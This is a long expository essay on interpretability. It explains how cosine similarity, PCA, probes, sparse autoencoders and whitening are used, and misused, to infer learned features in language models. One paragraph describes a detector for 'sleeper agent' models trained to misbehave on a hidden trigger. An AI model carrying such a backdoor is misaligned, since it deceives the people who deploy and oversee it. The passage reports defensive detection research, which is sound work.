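# What the geometry of neural network activations can and cannot show about learned features

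## What kind of argument runs from activation geometry to learned features?

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. The list at a given layer, for a given position in the input, is an *activation*. Just as a list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, a list of 4,096 numbers marks a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The activations for many inputs form a cloud in that space, where some points lie close together, some groups line up, and some trace a curve. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks have learned and how they compute, often use this geometry to support claims about *features*. Features are the properties of the input or the task that a network represents, such as the language of a sentence or the weekday it mentions.

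Researchers usually observe a pattern in the activations for some inputs, reason that a network that had learned features organised in a certain way would produce that pattern, and conclude that the network has learned features organised that way. This is an inference to an explanation, and it can go wrong in two ways. The pattern may instead come from chance, the statistics of the inputs, or a quirk of the measurement. And even if the activations do contain the feature, later layers may not use it.

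### Activations, features and directions

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position, the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back:

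new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from other positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms the information at the current position. Both take their input from the stream through weighted sums of its coordinates. Setting aside some rescaling steps, one could therefore rotate the whole space and the weights together without changing the network's behavior. A single coordinate of the stream need not mean anything, so researchers look at directions instead. Elhage and colleagues also point out that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it.

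The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that features are directions. An activation h is then roughly a weighted sum, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a feature's direction and each α is how strongly that feature is present. The idea predates transformers. In word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction stood for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) repeats this example but reports that one well-known set of embeddings scored 75% on analogies of this kind and under 30% on a larger test.

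A strong version of the hypothesis is that all features are directions, and a weak version is that some are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong version almost certainly false for transformer language models, but the weak version good enough to justify continued use of linear methods. Lee and colleagues fairly object that nothing could refute the weak version, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. They want each claim to name one model, one location in it, one feature and one dataset.

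"Linear" is ambiguous too. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates the idea that a feature is one-dimensional from the idea that features add (two at once give the sum of their vectors) and scale (a stronger feature gives a longer vector). A weekday feature could be two-dimensional and still add and scale. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that the field still has no agreed formulation of linearity.

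Papers define "feature" differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires a feature to be causally relevant to the concept it stands for, so geometry alone could never establish that something is a feature in this sense. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as any subspace of the activations and treats whether it has any meaning as a further empirical question.

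### The measurements

The *inner product* of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 12 + 12 = 24. Dividing by the product of the two lengths, here 5 × 5, gives the *cosine similarity*, 0.96. This division removes the effect of length, so cosine similarity depends only on direction. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, and 0 for vectors at right angles, or *orthogonal*, such as (3, 4) and (−4, 3).

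A *similarity matrix* is a table of the cosine similarities between the activations for every pair of inputs in a set. If three inputs produce the activations (3, 4), (4, 3) and (−4, 3), the scores are 0.96 for the first and second, 0 for the first and third, and −0.28 for the second and third. Neuroscientists build the same kind of table from distances instead of cosines. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) explain in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* that rotating all the activations together leaves the table unchanged, which lets researchers compare two brains, or a brain and a model, whose individual units do not correspond. However, populations of neurons that behave quite differently can also yield the same table.

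A *subspace* is the set of all points that can be reached by scaling and adding a few chosen directions, as the floor of a room is a two-dimensional subspace of the room. Projecting a point onto a subspace discards the part that lies outside it, so projecting (2, 5, 1) onto the first two axes gives (2, 5, 0). *Principal component analysis* (PCA) rotates the data to new axes, ordered by how much of the variance each accounts for. For the four points (2, 2), (−2, −2), (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), the first new axis runs along the diagonal and accounts for 94% of the variance, so one number per point describes them almost completely.

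A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from activations. For two-dimensional activations, a probe with weights (0, 1) outputs the second coordinate and might label a sentence "positive" when that coordinate is above zero.

Researchers use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) to look for directions without labelled data. They train it to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of directions, penalising both reconstruction error and the use of too many entries. If the dictionary is (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the SAE can rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6) by doubling the third entry. This dictionary has three directions in two dimensions because many researchers suspect that networks hold more features than they have dimensions, on directions that are only nearly orthogonal. They call this *superposition*, and Barez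 and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis in large language models.

### Six structural claims

*Structural claims* are about how features are organised. Six recur, and three of these rely on angles. High cosine similarity is the usual evidence that two features are the same. To find duplicates in an SAE's dictionary, Barez and colleagues recommend comparing every pair of directions, then checking whether features with similar directions also tend to be active together.

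Researchers use orthogonality as evidence that features are distinct. In work that Lee and colleagues review, Park and colleagues found that directions for concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and English-to-French translation, were orthogonal in the language model LLaMA 2 7B under a specially chosen inner product. However, two random directions in such a high-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal. Park and colleagues then extended the idea to hierarchy. Because a mammal is a kind of animal, the step from the "animal" vector to the "mammal" vector should be orthogonal to the "animal" vector, and the measured cosine was close to zero.

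Other claims rest on the shape of the whole cloud of activations. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) shows that the days of the week and the months of the year form rings in layer 7 of GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI language model, which suggests that the network represents the calendar as a circle. When a few PCA axes carry most of the variance, researchers conclude that a feature or a task occupies few dimensions. Elhage and colleagues used PCA to find that the vectors for input and output tokens lie mostly in a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions. *Talking Heads* describes a three-dimensional subspace of GPT-2 through which earlier layers pass information to later ones. In that study, the researchers also moved activations within the subspace.

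The remaining claim is that two models have learned the same features if their similarity matrices for the same inputs are alike. The Platonic representation hypothesis says that models trained separately on similar tasks converge on a common representation. Barez and colleagues find better support for shared algorithms than for shared representations, and note that recent studies found the similarity scores fragile.

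### Four levels of claim

A phrase like "the model represents weekdays as a circle" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Level | The weekday circle as an example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Weekday activations lie on a ring in this layer | Recorded activations from a stated set of inputs, compared with a null model such as random vectors or an untrained network |
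| Readability | The position on the ring tells an observer which day it is | A simple probe that works on new inputs and beats a control with shuffled labels |
| Effect | Moving an activation round the ring changes the day the model names | An intervention on the activation, with a measured change in output |
| Mechanism | The model works out "two days after Friday" by moving round the ring | Interventions whose predicted results, at intermediate steps too, differ from those of rival accounts |

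Geometry can support the claims in the first two rows. Kriegeskorte and Wei note that the distances between response patterns determine what information a decoder could extract from them, so shape and readability are closely related. But a probe may read a different property from the one the experimenter has in mind. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, imagine an experimenter who looks for a neural response to the ripeness of apples and tests only a variety that reddens as it ripens. The experimenter can't tell a response to colour from a response to ripeness without also testing apples that are ripe and green. Researchers can also wrongly conclude that information isn't readable because they probed for the wrong property. Lee and colleagues cite a network trained on the board game Othello, from which linear probes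 recovered black versus white discs with only 62–75% accuracy. When the probes were trained on "mine" versus "yours", accuracy reached 99%.

For some purposes, it is enough that information can be read from the activations. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. The detector is a single direction, the difference between average activations on "yes" and "no" answers to a few generic questions about doing something dangerous. It separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99% (50% is chance, 100% perfect ranking). Such a detector has to flag the right inputs, and it can do so whether or not the model itself uses that direction.

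Claims about what the network does need causal evidence. Pohl and colleagues write that "use implies causality", and passive recording cannot rule out an unobserved common cause of both the activation and the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues give the example of refusal, in which a chat model declines harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer might encode something else that drives both the activations and the refusal.

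Researchers intervene on activations to test whether information that can be read from them also affects what the model does. *Ablation* removes something from an activation, such as its component along one direction. Ablating the second axis turns (3, 4) into (3, 0). *Steering* adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. For example, strengthening an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet shifted its text towards the bridge.

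An *interchange intervention* replaces part of one input's activation with the same part from another input, then checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. If the network computes x + y at some location and then adds z, replacing the activation there during a run on (1, 2, 3) with its value from a run on (4, 5, 6) should change the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS) for cases where nobody knows which directions to swap. DAS uses gradient descent to learn a rotation of the activation space after which swapping chosen coordinates has the predicted effect.

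Showing that an intervention has an effect does not establish the mechanism behind it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from birdsong research. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops the song, but permanent damage to the same region causes only a temporary deficit, so the loss of song partly reflected disruption elsewhere. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state what operation a component performs and to derive from it which downstream quantities should change, when they should change, and which should stay the same.

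### A property that is visible but unread

A property can be readable from an activation without affecting the network's output, as language is in this two-dimensional example. The activation's first coordinate is 2 for a French sentence and −2 for an English one. Its second coordinate is 2 for positive sentiment and −2 for negative. The next layer multiplies the first coordinate by 0 and the second by 1, and no other part of the network uses either coordinate.

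| Sentence | Activation | Output | Output with A ablated | Output with B ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, positive | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| French, negative | (2, −2) | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| English, positive | (−2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| English, negative | (−2, −2) | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The four activations are the corners of a square. The two properties, A and B, lie on orthogonal axes, each axis carries half the variance, and a probe reads either property perfectly. Reflecting the square across its diagonal swaps A and B but leaves the square unchanged, so any measurement based on angles, distances or variance must give them the same score. Yet A does not affect the output. Steering along A's axis changes nothing, and neither does an interchange intervention that copies the A coordinate from another sentence. Copying the B coordinate from a positive sentence into a negative one changes the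 output from −2 to 2.

The wrong property can even be the most prominent one in the geometry. If French and English were at 10 and −10, the language axis would carry 96% of the variance and PCA would rank it first, but the output would not change.

Geiger and colleagues built a similar decoy from their adding task. Given the digits i, j and k, the network stores i + j, i + j + k and k in three places, with output weights of 0, 1 and 0. A probe finds i + j perfectly in the first place and k in the third, as if the network added i and j first and then added k. But overwriting the stored i + j for (1, 2, 3) with its value for (4, 5, 6) leaves the output at 6, because that place has an output weight of 0.

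The toy assumes that nothing later in the network reads A. That may not hold in a transformer, because information persists in the residual stream, and a property that the next layer ignores may matter ten layers later. Trained networks do contain unread properties, though. Hu and colleagues cite work in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, on a counting task. In the final layer, probes decoded the count accurately from the patches containing the objects, but replacing those activations with ones from another image did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement did change the answer, although probes there recovered little about the count.

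## How much structure appears by chance in a high-dimensional space?

In a space of thousands of dimensions, almost every pair of random vectors is nearly perpendicular, whereas in a plane two random vectors can meet at any angle. A few random points in a high-dimensional space also form the corners of a nearly regular polyhedron. A researcher who reports either pattern in a language model has to show that it is stronger than chance would produce in a space of that dimension. The clearest dispute over this is about how models arrange categories such as "animal" and "mammal".

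### Angles between random directions

The cosine between two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. Rotating the whole space leaves angles unchanged, so we can rotate it until the first vector is (1, 0, 0, …, 0). The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second vector. That coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is 0. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1 and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. Because the mean is 0, the standard deviation is the square root of that average.

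The cosine of the angle between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.58 in three dimensions. This falls to 0.022 in 2,048 dimensions, the width of Google's Gemma-2B model, and to 0.016 in 4,096. At Gemma-2B's width, about 95% of random pairs lie within 2.5 degrees of a right angle. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derived the full distribution of such angles, including the most extreme ones in a large set. The extremes matter because researchers usually compare many pairs at once. A set of 1,000 random directions contains 499,500 pairs, and in 2,048 dimensions the largest cosine among them is typically about 0.10.

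So a cosine of 0.01 between two concept vectors is almost worthless as evidence that the model keeps the concepts apart. A cosine of 0.2 lies nine standard deviations from zero and does need an explanation. The formula assumes that directions spread evenly over the space, though. Real activations crowd into fewer directions, which makes chance cosines larger, so a baseline built from the model's own vectors is safer than 1/√d. (Whole subspaces overlap by chance too, and by more as their dimensions grow.)

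### Any few categories form a simplex

The *convex hull* of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For two points it is a line segment, for three a triangle, and for four a tetrahedron. A *polytope* is the convex hull of finitely many points. A *simplex* is a polytope whose points span as many dimensions as their number allows, so three points form one unless they lie on a line, and four form one unless they lie in a plane.

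Four points in a 2,048-dimensional space lie in a three-dimensional slice of it. A fifth random point could fall inside their convex hull, a tetrahedron, only if it lay in that slice. It would have to satisfy 2,045 equations at once, and the probability of that is zero. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) similarly concludes that when a dataset has more dimensions than points, a new point almost never lands in the convex hull of the old ones. Having more points than dimensions hardly raises the probability. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) reviews a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 for points spread evenly through a ball. A new point has a real chance of landing inside the hull only once there are around 2^(d/2)/d others, which is roughly 10^305 for d = 2,048.

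If the vectors for "mammal", "bird", "fish" and "reptile" form the corners of a tetrahedron, we haven't learned anything about the model yet, because the vectors for four unrelated words would also form one.

### Whitening and the causal inner product

A language model's output layer stores an *unembedding vector* γ(y) for each token y in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, the model takes the inner product of its final activation λ(x) with every unembedding vector and converts these scores, or logits, into probabilities:

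P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

Suppose someone multiplies every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A, and every final activation by the inverse of A's transpose. The scores and predictions stay the same, but the angles among the unembedding vectors change. The model's behaviour doesn't fix those angles, so a researcher who wants to interpret them must first choose an inner product.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposed the *causal inner product*, under which the directions for gender and translation were orthogonal. It is chosen so that any two concepts that can vary independently have orthogonal directions. This determines which cosines must be zero, but not what the other cosines should be.

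In practice they estimate this inner product by *whitening*, a linear transformation that gives the data equal variance in every direction and removes correlations between directions. The formula subtracts the average unembedding vector and multiplies by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix, the table of variances and correlations among the coordinates:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

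For example, the points (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) have a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 3, so the points become the corners of a square. The cosine between the first two points falls from 0.8 to 0.

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended this to hierarchies. They reason that adding an "animal" vector to the final activation should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. If such vectors exist, a short proof shows that the "animal" vector is at right angles to both the difference between "mammal" and "animal" and the difference between "bird" and "mammal". They also prove that the vectors for a category's members form a simplex if the model can set the members' probabilities freely.

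To test this, they took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by "is a kind of" relations. Each concept had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They fitted a vector to each concept using a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the concept's words have a large average projection and little spread. The cosine between a parent's vector and the step from it to a child's vector was near zero across the hierarchy in Gemma-2B, and largely also in LLaMA-3-8B.

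### Invented categories pass the same test

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) reran the code on material where the theory gives no reason to expect these patterns. They tried sets of emotion words, five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each, and the original animal categories with a random matrix in place of Gemma's trained unembeddings. They again saw orthogonal vectors and simplices in the plots, and concluded that both results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces.

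Their argument is easiest to follow with a toy vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. Because there are no more tokens than dimensions, whitening can make all the token vectors orthogonal (ignoring the centring step), and here each also has length 1. We can then make up a hierarchy in which a, b and c are "bleggs" and d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b a "nant" and c a "blip". Each category's vector is the mean of its members, so blegg = (a + b + c)/3 and rube = (d + e + f)/3, and "token" is the mean of all six.

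| What must be orthogonal | With real categories | With invented ones |
|---|---|---|
| A parent and the step to its child | animal · (mammal − animal) | blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 |
| A parent and the difference between two children | animal · (bird − mammal) | blegg · (nant − lant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 |
| A difference between parents and a difference between children | (animal − plant) · (bird − mammal) | (blegg − rube) · (nant − lant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 |
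| Two successive steps down | (mammal − animal) · (dog − mammal) | (blegg − token) · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 − 1/6 + 1/6 = 0 |

All four relations hold exactly, even though the categories are meaningless. The published version of the example uses the sum a + b + c for "blegg", which makes the first relation give −2 instead of 0. Using the mean gives 0, and the mean is also the vector given by Park and colleagues' definition here.

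The toy example generalises to categories of any size. Suppose a parent category has N words, a child has n of them, and all the word vectors are orthogonal with length 1. The inner product of the two means has n terms of 1/(nN) each, which add up to 1/N. The inner product of the parent's mean with itself is also 1/N, so the parent's mean is orthogonal to the difference between the child's mean and the parent's, whichever words the child contains. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all their vectors orthogonal, but nearly orthogonal vectors give nearly the same result.

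High dimensionality also explains why the nonsense plots look so clean. For any hundred linearly independent vectors in 2,048 dimensions, there is a direction along which all hundred have exactly the same projection. A concept vector fitted to any list of words can come close to that direction, and a plot of those same words then shows a tight cluster. Park and colleagues' plots of the animal categories also show words used to fit the vectors.

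The emotion experiment is less convincing. Golechha and colleagues expected "joy" and "sadness" to point in opposite directions, and took their apparent orthogonality as evidence that whitening destroys meaning. But their plot didn't include a fitted vector for joy. When Park's team fitted both vectors to the same word lists, the cosine between them was 0.22, about ten standard deviations above chance. Words with opposite meanings also don't have to point in opposite directions, since a sentence that could end in "joy" can often end in "sadness" too.

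### What survives the controls

The first version of Park and colleagues' paper lacked adequate baselines. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 has several, and some establish much more than others.

One baseline replaces each concept's true parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosine between the "parent" and the step to the "child" then falls far below zero. This result doesn't rule out chance as the source of the orthogonality, although Park and colleagues take it to show that high dimension alone doesn't produce it. Unrelated vectors that are nearly orthogonal by chance would also give a strongly negative cosine. If u and v have equal length and are at right angles, the cosine between v − u and u is −1/√2, or about −0.71.

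The better baseline is the shuffled one, which assigns the unembedding vectors to the wrong words at random. This destroys their meaning but keeps the list of which words belong to which concept. The parent-child relation still holds after the shuffle, as it does for bleggs, and an appendix to the paper derives why. Park and colleagues then break the overlap by fitting each concept to its own random 70% of words. The cosines stay near zero for the real vectors but move to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones, which they rightly call far from trivial in so many dimensions.

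The shuffled result of −0.2 is what unrelated words should give. For orthogonal word vectors and simple means, the inner product of parent and child is still 1/N on average after the separate sampling, but the parent's inner product with itself rises to 1/(0.7N) because it now averages over fewer words. The difference is therefore negative, and the cosine is −0.24 for a child half the size of its parent and −0.16 for one a quarter of the size. Real categories don't show this effect because their words share a common component, so two different samples of animal words have nearly the same mean.

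That is good evidence that the category has a real direction, but weaker evidence for orthogonality as a separate discovery. If a parent's children divide up its words between them, the parent's mean is the average of the children's means, weighted by size. The inner products between the parent's mean and the differences from it to each child's mean must then have a weighted average of exactly zero, whatever the vectors are. This arithmetic does not guarantee that the inner product for each child is close to zero, but in the model it is, which means that mammals and birds are about equally "animal".

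The most convincing control uses words that were left out of the fit. Park and colleagues scaled the projections so that a concept's training words average 1 by construction, even if the concept is meaningless. With the real vectors, held-out words from the same concept also scored near 1, while random words scored near 0. After shuffling, the held-out words dropped to about 0. An arbitrary list of objects has no held-out members that would score near 1, so this result separates real categories from invented ones, which the simplex plots can't do.

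Sibling concepts are also more similar than chance would predict. "Mammal" and "bird" have a substantial positive cosine in the real model, as they should if both contain an "animal" component, but such pairs are nearly orthogonal after shuffling. Angles that differ from 90 degrees are therefore the better evidence for a learned hierarchy. The paper's intervention, which adds a parent direction to the final activation, gives little independent support because the resulting change in output scores is itself an inner product with unembedding vectors.

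### Does whitening reveal the structure or create it?

Without whitening, the parent-child cosines in Gemma are not close to zero. Park and colleagues see this as support for the causal inner product, which they think uncovers the true geometry. A sceptic can reply that the purpose of whitening is roughly to make vectors orthogonal. Comparing the cosines with and without whitening can't show which view is right.

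*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that an SAE trained on the raw unembedding matrix found features with no coherent meaning, unlike one trained on the whitened matrix. This is some evidence for whitening the data first, but many other ways of evening out the variance might work just as well.

Whitening depends on a set of axes and the variance along each one. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested whether the particular axes matter. It compared real covariance matrices with fake ones that kept the true variances but had random axes, using each to carry concept directions from one language to another in 17 models and four language pairs. Whitening beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of the 68 cases with the real axes and in 51.0% with random axes. This task differs from recovering a hierarchy, so the result doesn't refute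 the hierarchy results, but an inner product meant to capture how concepts relate did poorly here.

In the same paper, Acharya and colleagues measured whether concept directions in activations favour the high-variance or the low-variance axes of the unembedding matrix. On their scale, zero means that a direction spreads over the axes in proportion to their variance, and negative scores mean that it leans towards the low-variance axes. Concepts averaged −0.28, and the score was negative for all 17 models. But random directions in the same spaces scored between −0.16 and −0.28, so much of this lean can arise by chance. Relative to matched random directions, the average lean was −0.08, less than a third of the raw score, and concepts leaned further than chance in 13 of the 17 models.

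Comparison with a null model can also strengthen a finding. For differences between unembedding vectors, Acharya and colleagues used 1,000 random token pairs as the null model. Those pairs scored about −0.10 on average, while pairs that differ in one concept scored about +0.07. This gap was highly significant in all four models tested, although a score of 0.07 would look negligible if compared with zero.

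### Structure that beats chance can still have a simple source

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, agree that the hierarchy in Gemma's unembeddings is real and attribute it to how often words appear near each other. In Wikipedia text, words close together in WordNet appear near each other more often. For example, "tree" appears near "plant" more often than near "organism". Nava and Wyart prove that if similarity depends only on distance in a regular tree and falls as distance grows, the main axes of variation must split the tree from coarse to fine. For a small tree of organisms, the second axis separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

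They looked for this pattern in many 15-word trees sampled from WordNet and used two shuffles as controls. The first assigned vectors to words at random across the whole vocabulary. The second kept each tree's own 15 vectors and only shuffled their positions in the tree, so clustering among related words could not by itself produce a better match than this control. Gemma's unembeddings matched the theory more closely than either control did. Activations from the middle layers of Gemma and Llama also matched it more closely than the controls, but the match was much weaker than in the unembeddings.

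Then they repeated Park and colleagues' test on artificial word vectors. They built these from a single rule, in which similarity falls by about 71% with each extra step between two words in the tree. There was no language model and no training. The parent-child cosines still clustered near zero, as they do in Gemma, though with more scatter, while vectors shuffled across the vocabulary gave displaced values. (Shuffled parents did too, but by the arithmetic above they would in any case.)

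So orthogonality between a parent and the step to its child doesn't require a mechanism for handling hierarchies. Any system that learns which words occur together should show it approximately. Nava and Wyart's result concerns where this geometry comes from. A network might still use it, and they allow that it may be useful.

### Language families under the same inner product

*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies the causal inner product to four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). It uses single-token translations to compute a direction for each of the 28 language pairs in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. It reports that language directions are stable and largely separable, and that each family forms a simplex orthogonal to its family direction.

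The directions are clearly more stable than expected by chance. For each translation pair, Marinov and colleagues recomputed the direction without that pair and projected the pair onto it. Projections of random word pairs centred on zero, while those of translation pairs were well above zero, though less clearly for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish. The directions also apply to running text. French and Spanish Wikipedia passages separated along directions involving French or Spanish, but overlapped along unrelated ones such as male to female.

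Separability is harder to judge. The 28 directions form 378 pairs, and in 168 of these the two directions share a language. Those pairs have a cosine of about 0.5 by default, because if e, f and g are orthogonal language vectors of length 1, the inner product of f − e and g − e is 1 and the product of their lengths is 2. The other 210 pairs should have cosines near zero by default, and Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening in high dimension can produce this. They base their case on the exceptions, which they find follow known relationships between languages.

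Looking at the exceptions is the right approach, but the paper gives no distribution of cosines for directions built from random word pairs, so a reader can't tell which exceptions are larger than noise. Related languages also share spellings, and therefore tokens. Marinov and colleagues trace some of German's overlap to capital letters, since German capitalizes all nouns. An exception well above chance can therefore still reflect spelling more than any representation of how languages are related.

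The simplex result doesn't exceed the baseline, because four points in thousands of dimensions form a tetrahedron whatever they stand for. The simplex's orthogonality to the family direction is the second relation in the table above, which bleggs and rubes also satisfy. A useful control would regroup the eight languages into false families, such as one containing English, French, Dutch and Italian, and repeat the measurement. If the orthogonality held equally well for the false families, it would not depend on the real division into Germanic and Romance.

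The tetrahedron's edge lengths are more promising evidence. Unrelated vectors of equal length would all be about the same distance apart, whereas Marinov and colleagues observe that more similar languages are closer together. They show this only in two- and three-dimensional plots, without a statistic or a shuffled comparison.

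## How can a few dominant dimensions distort cosine similarity?

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly orthogonal. Language model activations often point in similar directions instead, and those for two unrelated sentences can have a cosine similarity of 0.9 or higher. Most of that similarity usually comes from something all the activations share, such as a common mean or a few coordinates with very large values, so it is weak evidence that the model treats the two sentences as almost the same. Researchers call this crowding into a few directions *anisotropy*.

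### What a shared offset does to the cosine

Suppose every activation is the sum of an offset of length 3, shared by all inputs, and a part of length 1 that depends on the input. If the input-dependent parts are at right angles to the offset and to each other, only the offset contributes to the inner product of two activations, which is 3 × 3 = 9. Each activation has a squared length of 9 + 1 = 10, so the cosine similarity is 9/10 = 0.9, even though the input-dependent parts are at right angles. The mean of many such activations is very close to the offset, and subtracting it brings the cosine similarity down to about 0.

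For an offset of length m and individual parts of length s, the cosine is m²/(m² + s²). The average cosine therefore reaches 0.99 when the offset is about ten times as long as the individual parts.

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures anisotropy in two ways. One is the average cosine between random pairs of activations, which is 0.9 in the toy example. The other is the length of the mean activation divided by the average length of the activations, which is 3/√10, or about 0.95, in the same example. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports nearly the same values for a real language model, with a ratio of 0.950 and a median cosine of 0.90 for 169 activations representing demographic groups.

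### From word vectors to rogue dimensions

Shared offsets also occur in word vectors from methods older than transformers. In *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, Mimno and Thompson (2017) trained 50-dimensional word vectors on Wikipedia. The skip-gram method learns two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context. Each training step pulls a word's vector towards the context vector of a real neighbour and pushes it away from those of several randomly drawn words. Mimno and Thompson found that the word vectors all pointed in roughly the same direction and the context vectors pointed the opposite way.

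Early in training, each random word pushes about as hard as the real neighbour pulls. With five random words, the total push is about five times as strong as the pull, so the two sets of vectors separate. Using more random words made the word vectors align more closely with their mean, and vectors from GloVe, a similar method without this push, did not form such a cone. The shared direction therefore came from the training method, not from what the words mean. It also did little harm, since subtracting the mean only changed the correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.283 to 0.271 on one benchmark and from 0.556 to 0.575 on another.

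*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) studied ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, models in which a word's vector depends on its sentence. In GPT-2, the average cosine between randomly chosen words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. A high baseline like this can reverse the meaning of a result. Suppose a word's vectors in two different sentences have a cosine of 0.95. If random words average 0, the sentence has barely affected the word's vector, but if they average 0.99, the two vectors are less similar than those of two random words are on average. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's random-pair average from the similarities measured in that layer.

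Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so one can calculate each coordinate's contribution. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for 500,000 pairs of tokens in four models with 768 coordinates each. Three coordinates accounted for 97% of the average cosine similarity in GPT-2's final layer, and one accounted for 99.6% in layer 11 of XLNet. They named these coordinates *rogue dimensions*.

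A large but constant coordinate mostly raises all cosines together and may leave the ranking of pairs unchanged. A coordinate that varies widely can determine which pairs look similar. To tell these cases apart, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinates and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new cosines explained. With one coordinate removed, the new cosines explained 5% of the variation in BERT's layer 11 and 3% in XLNet's last layer. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% with one removed and 23% with three removed, so the original cosines in these layers depended mostly on a few coordinates.

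Those coordinates affected the models' predictions much less than they affected cosine similarity. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the final layer, the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed, though the mismatch was milder in BERT. Many rogue dimensions tracked full stops or position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, two tokens at the very start of a text had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

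Word frequency also affects the cosine. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) fitted a regression to 2,710 pairs of uses of the same word with the same meaning. The cosine fell by about 0.01 with each doubling of the word's frequency, or about 0.1 for a word a thousand times as common. Frequent words appear in more varied sentences, so part of that drop may reflect real differences in context.

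### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found even more extreme values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, which uses "activation" to mean the value of a single coordinate. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. Of roughly 40,000 values for a short input, at most four were massive. These always occurred in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The researchers also identified ten coordinates in this model that are moderately large at many tokens, and none of them was one of those two.

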